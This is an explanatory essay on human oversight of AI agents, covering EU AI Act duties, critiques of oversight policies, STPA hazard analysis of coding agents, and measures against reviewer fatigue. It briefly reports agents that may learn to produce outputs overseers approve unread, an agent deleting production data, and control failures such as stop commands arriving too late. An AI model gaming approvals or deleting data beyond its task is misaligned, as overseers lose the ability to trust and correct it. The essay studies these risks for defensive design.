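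MiFID II, the directive behind the regulation, requires trading venues to be able to halt trading briefly when a price moves sharply. This requirement complements the duties of trading firms, because a firm can follow its own orders across many markets, while a venue can follow many firms' orders in one market. But even together, these duties would not give anyone a full view of a crash like the one in 2010, which spread across firms and markets.

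Kill functionality cannot undo a completed trade, and if many firms use it at once, it can leave a market without buyers. Even so, the trading rules deal with several algorithms and clients acting through the same firm at the same time, a problem Article 14 mostly leaves out.

### Can oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that requirements for human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Others, such as Canada's directive on automated decision-making, stress that officials must keep their discretion. A third group requires oversight to be meaningful or effective, as the AI Act does.

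All three assume that people can provide effective oversight, but Green thought the evidence was against this. If he is right, requiring oversight fails and also does harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his charge that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

Suppose a benefits office wants to use software that wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants for fraud. The office would struggle to defend using the software without human review, so it promises that an official will review every flag. If the officials overturn one wrong flag in ten, the software still harms 4.5% of honest claimants. The office can now cite the review as a safeguard, and the software's maker can blame the officials for the remaining errors.

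The first approach also has a loophole. The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to add a person who changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. The court considered the two firms together, and a nominal human decision at the lender was not enough to avoid the restriction.

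Green proposed that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review this justification. The benefits office could provide the evidence about oversight by planting wrong flags among real ones in a trial and counting how many of the wrong ones its officials caught. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and to describe how oversight will work, but it doesn't require them to show that the oversight works.

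A trial of this kind may not predict later performance, because officials are probably more alert in a two-week trial than after two years, and the supplier may change the software in the meantime. Green's test could also keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, since nobody has to justify the old procedure. A fair test would compare the tool with that procedure.

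His pessimism about people also has exceptions. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed wrong risk scores because of a fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The study is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in a real job, but the staff had also heard the caller's account, so it does not show that reviewers who see only the score would catch them too.

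Green's argument that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is plausible as an account of incentives. Measuring the effect would require comparing the tools that agencies adopt with and without such policies. His proposal is useful even if the effect is small, because an agency that has tested its reviewers knows whether it can rely on them.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

One argument for a human role is contestability, meaning that the person affected can challenge a decision and get it changed. This argument does not depend on humans catching more errors. Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, it also gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. A rejected borrower might explain to a reviewer that the debt on file belongs to someone with the same name, while software that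 can use only the recorded data would reject them again.

Another argument is dignity. A person who loses a job or a benefit may reasonably want a human to consider their case and give reasons they can dispute, even if a machine would have reached the same answer. Sterz and colleagues also mention the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases and taking social norms into account.

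An official who signs without reading serves neither purpose, so these arguments support having reviewers hear complaints rather than glance at every decision. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a month, checking each one for a minute takes about 167 hours. If 300 people complain, spending half an hour on each complaint takes 150 hours and gives those cases thirty times as much attention.

Complaints don't reveal every mistake, though. People can't contest a decision they don't know about, which is one reason Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. People also have little reason to complain about mistakes in their favour. And if a system physically injures someone, a successful complaint comes too late to prevent the harm. Reviewing complaints therefore can't replace checking systems that can injure people, but for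 loans and benefits it may be the better use of an official's time.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues try to define what the law means by "effective". On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it.
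- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks this.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist in charge of a university's admissions software could use the power to override to make its results worse.

Sterz and colleagues say the first three together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions.

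In the AI Act, the powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no equivalent, because the law concerns what people do. But an employer can easily undermine an overseer's intentions. A manager who must find the best candidates and also prevent unfair hiring may have to choose between the two, and an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

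Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, and say that it depends on the case. They also did not run the experiments needed to determine which features of a job support which condition. Their list of conditions is most useful for identifying what an overseer lacks.

Suppose a recruiter uses software that ranks job applicants. Her employer bought it from a small firm, which built it on a second company's general-purpose AI system. That system runs on a third company's model. When the third company updates the model, the software begins to rank people with career breaks lower.

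| Condition | One applicant ranked too low | The fault in the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can override the ranking | She can stop using the software, but cannot correct the model or help applicants elsewhere |
| Epistemic access | She can read the application | She doesn't know about the update and may see too few cases to notice a pattern |
| Self-control | She has it if her workload allows | The same |
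| Fitting intentions | She wants a fair shortlist but has to fill the post | The same |

She may oversee single rankings effectively, but she does not effectively oversee the supply chain. The model's maker knows about the update, the software firm could switch to another model, and recruiters at many employers see the applicants. Together they may have the knowledge and power required, though no one person has enough. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions. It does not cover a group that meets them only in combination, although they say it could be adapted to cover one.

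### Duties between firms

The Act relies on Article 25 to get these firms to share what they know. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with a system, model, tool, service, component or process must agree in writing on what information, access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments explicitly added models to the list and introduced fines for breaching this duty.

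A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the recruiter's employer had used an ordinary AI assistant to rank applicants, it would have changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and taken on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

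Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the duty to make a written agreement covers only the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which leaves gaps. In the hiring example, the software firm has a contract with the company that supplies the general-purpose system but none with the model's maker, and it may not know who that is. Schnurr recommends that each firm obtain information from its direct supplier and pass it down the chain. That would be much easier to run than separate agreements with everyone, but Article 25 contains almost nothing on what a supplier may demand from the firms above it. If the middle company never asked to hear about updates, the warning would not reach the software firm.

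Schnurr would also limit the statutory duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider of a high-risk system about that system. Without some limit of this kind, rules meant for hiring or medicine could apply to any firm that sells a general digital service. But Schnurr's limit would leave the model's maker with no direct duty to the software firm, even though the maker's update caused the problem. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty, though the paper states that its conclusions are independent.

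Some suppliers have no contract. An AI agent may call an online search service while running, and the results can change what it does. The search company may not know that its service is helping to rank job applicants. The open-source exemption probably does not apply, because a service can be free to use without being open-source. Article 25 also leaves unclear whether a supplier can avoid the duty to make a written agreement by banning high-risk uses in its terms. Schnurr thinks it should be able to, unless its own conduct shows that it knew of such a use and accepted it.

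The Act also leaves unclear how much a supplier must reveal. It requires "necessary" information but protects trade secrets, and a supplier may regard its error rates as secret. Schnurr suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more when the component has more influence on the system's risks. That influence is hard to judge in a system made of several agents, because some risks may arise only from how the agents interact. Each model's maker could supply accurate documents about its own product without anyone having tested the combination. The provider of the high-risk system would need such a test to assess it, but Article 25 does not settle how much the company that assembled the agents must help with the test.

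## Designing and analysing the system as a whole

An organisation that combines several agents needs a way to find dangers that arise from how they interact. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been developing one since 2004. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas older methods look mainly for parts that break.

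The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a problem with car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device therefore disabled rental cars parked on a moving ferry, and they could not drive off in port. The ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken, and testing the device or the ferry alone would not have revealed the problem.

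In STPA, a controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else and gets information back about the result. Engineers at Google, who use STPA on the company's own software, list four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a picture of the process, and a way to observe it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people affected find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. "Two aircraft are too close together" is a hazard, while "the radio fails" is only a possible cause of one.
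2. Draw the control structure, which means who controls whom, by what actions, and what feedback returns.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give one when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it too long.
4. Explain how each unsafe action could arise. The controller may have broken down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller, or have a false picture of the situation. The analyst also looks for correct commands that never take effect.

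### Two developers and a release system

An imaginary online shop employs two developers, Priya and Jonas. Each supervises a coding agent, and both agents change the same code base. An automatic release system tests every approved change and releases it if all the tests pass. If more than 1% of requests to the shop then fail, the system restores the previous version.

The shop has promised to delete customers' orders after 30 days, and Priya has to keep that promise. Her agent writes a program that deletes older orders. Jonas has to improve refunds, so his agent builds a page where customers can claim a refund up to 60 days after buying. The page looks up the original order.

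The losses to prevent are that customers don't get money they are owed and that the shop violates their privacy. Each has a matching hazard:

- H1: The shop has deleted records that it still needs.
- H2: The shop holds personal data for longer than it has promised.

The control structure looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Her agent and the clean-up program | Sets tasks, approves changes, pauses the clean-up | Her agent's plans, summaries and questions |
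| Jonas | His agent | Sets tasks, approves changes | His agent's plans, summaries and questions |
| Each agent | The shared code base | Edits code | File contents, test results |
| Release system | The live shop | Releases a change, returns to the previous version | Test results, share of failed requests |

Drawing the structure already shows that both developers influence how long an order is kept, but they get no feedback from each other and nobody in the structure has authority over both. This is a flaw because their aims conflict. Preventing H1 means keeping orders longer, and preventing H2 means deleting them sooner. Leveson and Thomas note that a diagram can reveal controllers who may give conflicting commands and cannot detect or resolve the conflict.

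The third step gives unsafe actions of every type:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Priya does not pause the clean-up when refund claims begin to fail | H1 |
| Given when unsafe | The release system puts the clean-up live although the refund page needs older orders | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The release system puts the clean-up live before the shop has copied the refund details elsewhere | H1 |
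| Stopped too soon | Priya pauses the clean-up but restarts it before Jonas has changed the refund page | H1 |
| Applied too long | Priya leaves the clean-up paused for months | H2 |

The handbook calls the four types provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the situations in which an action would be dangerous.

The last step is to work out why the release system would put the clean-up live. The system releases whatever passes the tests. The clean-up's tests check that old orders disappear. The refund page's tests create an order and claim a refund seconds later, so they never involve an order more than 30 days old. Both programs pass, separately and together, because nobody has written a test that claims a refund on a 45-day-old order.

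The feedback after release is no better. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests an hour, of which 20 are refund claims, and 8 of those fail because the order has been deleted. That is a failure rate of 0.008%, far below the 1% at which the release system would roll back. Rolling back would not help much anyway, because it would restore the old code but not the deleted orders.

Jonas hears of the failed claims first, but he cannot pause the clean-up. Priya can pause it, but to her the failures look like a fault in the refund page. Each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The handbook associates this danger with controllers who share a process but have no link between them.

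Delay can make the right command useless. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to coding agents inside a typical AI company, with a safety team above the engineers and their agents. One unsafe action they identified was the safety team stopping an agent only after it had done harm. The team might see the need at once but lose time on internal procedure, or the warning might wait in a queue. Testing the stop command alone would not reveal either delay, because the command itself works.

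A real outage at Google had similar causes. Google limits the computing capacity of its internal services, and a program lowers the limit for any service that consistently uses less. In 2021 the program received far too low a figure for a critical service and calculated a new limit below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but there was no alert that a cut was pending. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage. The program had followed its rule correctly. The engineers had studied that rule closely but paid less attention to the information it relied on.

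### Comparison with older methods

Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and works forward to the effects. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that such methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook, invented STPA, and the handbook cites only presentations at STPA workshops as evidence for this claim.

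Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) report a more independent test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes, or TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen), and wrote down safety requirements for the software.

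| | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA found the most requirements but also took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost. It found 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so it found slightly more per minute. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use.

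The experiment is small, with only three group results for each method. The percentages are shares of what all the groups found together, so they don't account for anything that every group missed. A count also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a vital one. A member of the research team was developing software for STPA, so the researchers were not entirely neutral.

Evidence from industry is more practical but includes no comparison. Google reports that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios, which it could fix before they caused an outage. It does not say how many would have led to one.

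*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to wider use of STPA is its cost. It describes a tool in which a language model does part of the work, then applies STPA to the tool. This revealed hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with known errors still in them. Automating the analysis makes it cheaper but adds another machine that someone has to oversee.

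STPA also depends on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. The shop could rank its hazards by the severity of the resulting losses but not by likelihood, because STPA considers the worst case and gives no probabilities. Older methods can still estimate likelihood where the parts are simple and fail independently. For example, a fault tree can estimate how often two backup disks will fail together.

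STPA is also not the best way to find dangers that build up slowly, so Carlucci and colleagues added the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. In one pattern, controls that were supposed to back each other up weaken together because a company gradually relaxes them under the same pressure to work faster. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more code but no extra time.

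In another pattern, a company switches to a new model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. In a third, agents write so much of the code and so many of the tests that their habits become the standard for judging later work. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can say what a company should look for but not how often these patterns occur.

### Choosing design measures

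An STPA ends in constraints, such as "the shop must not delete records that it still needs", and designers then need measures to enforce them. The main measures for a system like the shop address different hazards:

| Measure | Hazard it addresses | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces | One agent overwrites another's unfinished work | Conflicts surface later, when someone merges the changes | Weak for joint results: agents that worked apart satisfied both of two colliding requests only 16% of the time |
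| Narrow access rights | An agent changes or deletes something outside its task | Work stops when a right is missing, and someone must keep the rights up to date | Moderate: a narrower token would have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, but nobody has measured the general effect |
| Approval of plans instead of every step | Overseers approve by reflex, and agents build the wrong thing | An agent may depart from its plan | Indirect: Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts |
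| A stated order of precedence | Two controllers give opposite commands | The rule may be wrong in an unforeseen case | Strong that its absence is dangerous (Überlingen), weaker that people will follow it |
| Automatic checks | A dangerous command gets through | False alarms, and no protection against dangers nobody described | Strong for catching obviously dangerous commands, but little data on false alarms |
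| Circuit breakers | Harm spreads faster than people can react | Stopping can harm others who depend on the system | Weak: the 2010 trading pause has no comparison case |
| A display that ranks requests | An urgent request waits behind trivial ones | Problems that no machine reports stay off the list | Mixed: a dashboard helped developers notice requests, but one display distracted drone operators |
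| Spare staff | One cause makes many machines ask for help at once | Idle time on most days | Strong in theory, with the San Francisco blackout as a consistent case |
| Practice in manual work | People can no longer take over | Slower work during practice | Moderate for attention, weak for skills over years |
| Planted test errors | Overseers approve without reading | Reviewing time, and a risk that a planted error reaches the live system | Indirect: experience of failures in training made people check more |
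| Shared logs | Controllers act on different pictures of the system | Less privacy, and someone has to read them | Moderate: success rose from 16% to 54% when the second agent could see the first one's finished work |

Several of these safeguards would not have protected the shop's refunds. Separate workspaces don't help when two changes never touch the same file. Narrow access rights would not have blocked the clean-up, because it was meant to delete old orders. A shared log would have recorded both decisions, but only a reader who knew what to look for would have connected them.

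Approval of plans could have worked if every plan had to list the data that the new code deletes or relies on. A simple program could then compare the lists and find that both include orders. A rule of precedence would determine what happens next. For instance, a change that deletes data could wait until everyone whose code reads that data has agreed, with the head of engineering deciding if they have not agreed within a week. This could delay the privacy work by up to a week. The two developers might well find a way to satisfy both aims, such as keeping the order number and the amount but deleting the customer's name and address.

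A circuit breaker would need a better signal than the share of all requests that fail. Among refund claims, 8 failures out of 20 is a failure rate of 40%, but at 20 claims an hour a single failure is 5%, so a limit of 1% would stop the clean-up at every isolated error. A limit of five failures in an hour would be more practical. The clean-up could also hide orders for a week before deleting them and notify Jonas when it hides them, which would avoid Google's mistake of having a delay that nobody knew about.

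Planted errors take a long time to show how well an individual reviewer performs. If a reviewer meets one planted error each working day and catches 10 of 20 in a month, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. That range is too wide to compare two reviewers, though combined results from a whole team would soon show whether its reviews work at all.

### Rules that an agent cannot bypass

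*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of STPA to turn hazards into rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. When a user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless alone, but together they reveal private information.

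The designers first list everyone affected and what they value, then turn each value into a possible loss and derive requirements. They next write these as exact rules about which data may go where and which actions must follow one another. A separate program checks every action before the agent can carry it out. The rules have four levels, which at the shop might contain the following:

- Blocked: an agent deletes live records directly.
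- Required: any change that shortens how long the shop keeps data triggers a message to everyone whose code reads that data.
- Allowed without asking: an agent edits and tests code in its own workspace.
- Confirmed by a person: a new program starts deleting live data.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a mathematical model of the calendar agent. A program searched every sequence of actions up to a certain length. It quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules in place, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules.

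The guarantee covers only what the model contains. It also depends on correct labels, because an appointment mistakenly marked "public" can still go out by email. Doshi and colleagues planned to build a working version next. They recommend the approach for agents with one narrow task, since it is hard to state in advance what a general-purpose agent must never do.

### Protecting the overseer's judgement

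Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi focus more on the people who receive the requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI weakens the attention and skill needed to check it. They extend Bainbridge's argument to a new danger, which arises because companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If a tired overseer approves a fluent summary without reading it, the approval counts as a success, and later versions may become better at producing summaries that people approve unread. This feedback loop is plausible, but they do not measure it.

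Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi divide their remedies into six groups. The first is deliberate friction, where overseers might record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval. Another is decision design, which saves overseers' attention for the choices that need it, for example by presenting a finished unit of work instead of fifty separate steps.

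An organisation can monitor reviewers' behaviour for signs that their reviews have become careless. A reviewer may spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the organisation can give them a break, a different task or more training.

The other three groups concern how work is organised. Training includes regularly doing the underlying task without AI. Scheduling covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Role design means choosing competent overseers, rewarding careful work, and giving oversight to someone who does not benefit when the agent's output is approved.

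That last measure has an extra advantage in a network. If Jonas had reviewed the work of Priya's agent and Priya had reviewed the work of his, each would have seen the other's change before it went live. Rotation is more of a trade-off, because a rested colleague is more alert but has to learn what each agent has been doing, and the handover can go wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a request open for a minute without reading it. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

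The inventory draws on research into many kinds of work, and a few of the ideas are new. Nobody has tested the measures together on people who oversee coding agents. Usefully, many of them don't depend on the overseer noticing a problem. For example, a schedule can require a break that a tired reviewer may not realise they need.

### Writing down who oversees what

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, is mainly about how to organise oversight. It names three levels: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight. At every level, the overseer repeats the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

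An overseer needs information they can notice and interpret correctly to monitor a system, and authority, skill, willingness and a feasible action to intervene. At the shop, Jonas can see the failed refund claims but has no information about the clean-up and no authority to pause it. Someone with systemic oversight could have noticed that the claims began to fail on the day of a release, but the shop has given nobody that role.

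Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template with entries for the task, the AI system, the people, the organisation and each step of the cycle. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that the two official overseers might each leave the work to the other.

These trials show that people can complete the template and learn something from it, but not that overseers then catch more errors. The researchers who designed the template also ran the trials. Each template describes the oversight of one AI system, so the shop could complete one for each agent, with a competent overseer in both, and still overlook the conflict over old orders. The template includes a question about how oversight fits in with other teams, but it has no procedure like STPA's for going through those teams'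 actions one by one. An organisation could use STPA to find the dangerous actions and the template to record who watches for each. Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible in systems of many interacting agents.

### Better approval or fewer approvals

These proposals reflect a wider dispute over whether to improve human approval or to give routine checks to machines and keep people for setting goals and handling exceptions.

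One argument for machine oversight is that people's attention is limited. Doshi and colleagues point out that frequent requests for confirmation make people tired and inattentive, and suggest asking only when a decision could lead to a real loss. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the thousandth request as to the first. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

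Mitchell and colleagues reply that designers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every way the agents might fail. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make human oversight unnecessary. Systems that serve different people will still face conflicting needs, and companies judge alignment partly by approvals that may be careless. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes action.

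The two sides overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do among their remedies, and Doshi and colleagues keep human confirmation for unclear or high-stakes actions. They disagree mostly about how much of the danger a designer can describe in advance. A designer can easily write a rule against sending private data to outsiders, but not so easily one against building something the customer will hate.

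Moving checks to machines makes regular manual work more important, because people who see only exceptions get little everyday practice. If an organisation uses none of the saved time for this work, its staff will probably lose their skill.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents of AI companies describe controls such as access rights and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes and updates the policies behind them. The documents also name someone who can widen the use of a model but nobody who can narrow it. In a network, a common set of rules can cover every agent at once, which no individual overseer can do, but a mistake in those rules also affects every agent.

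On balance, the case for moving routine checks away from people is stronger wherever a designer can state the right answer beforehand. Asking people to read hundreds of harmless commands uses up their attention and catches little. But neither a careful reader nor a perfect classifier would have caught the shop's refund problem. Suppose each of the two developers answers 150 prompts a day. None of the 300 prompts contained a dangerous command, so there would have been no reason to refuse one.

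The developers needed time to compare their plans. At 20 seconds per prompt, each spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. If rules handled 90% of the prompts, each would save 45 minutes a day and could spend 15 of them discussing with the other what their agents were about to change. Someone would still need the authority to choose between privacy and refunds when the two developers could not agree.
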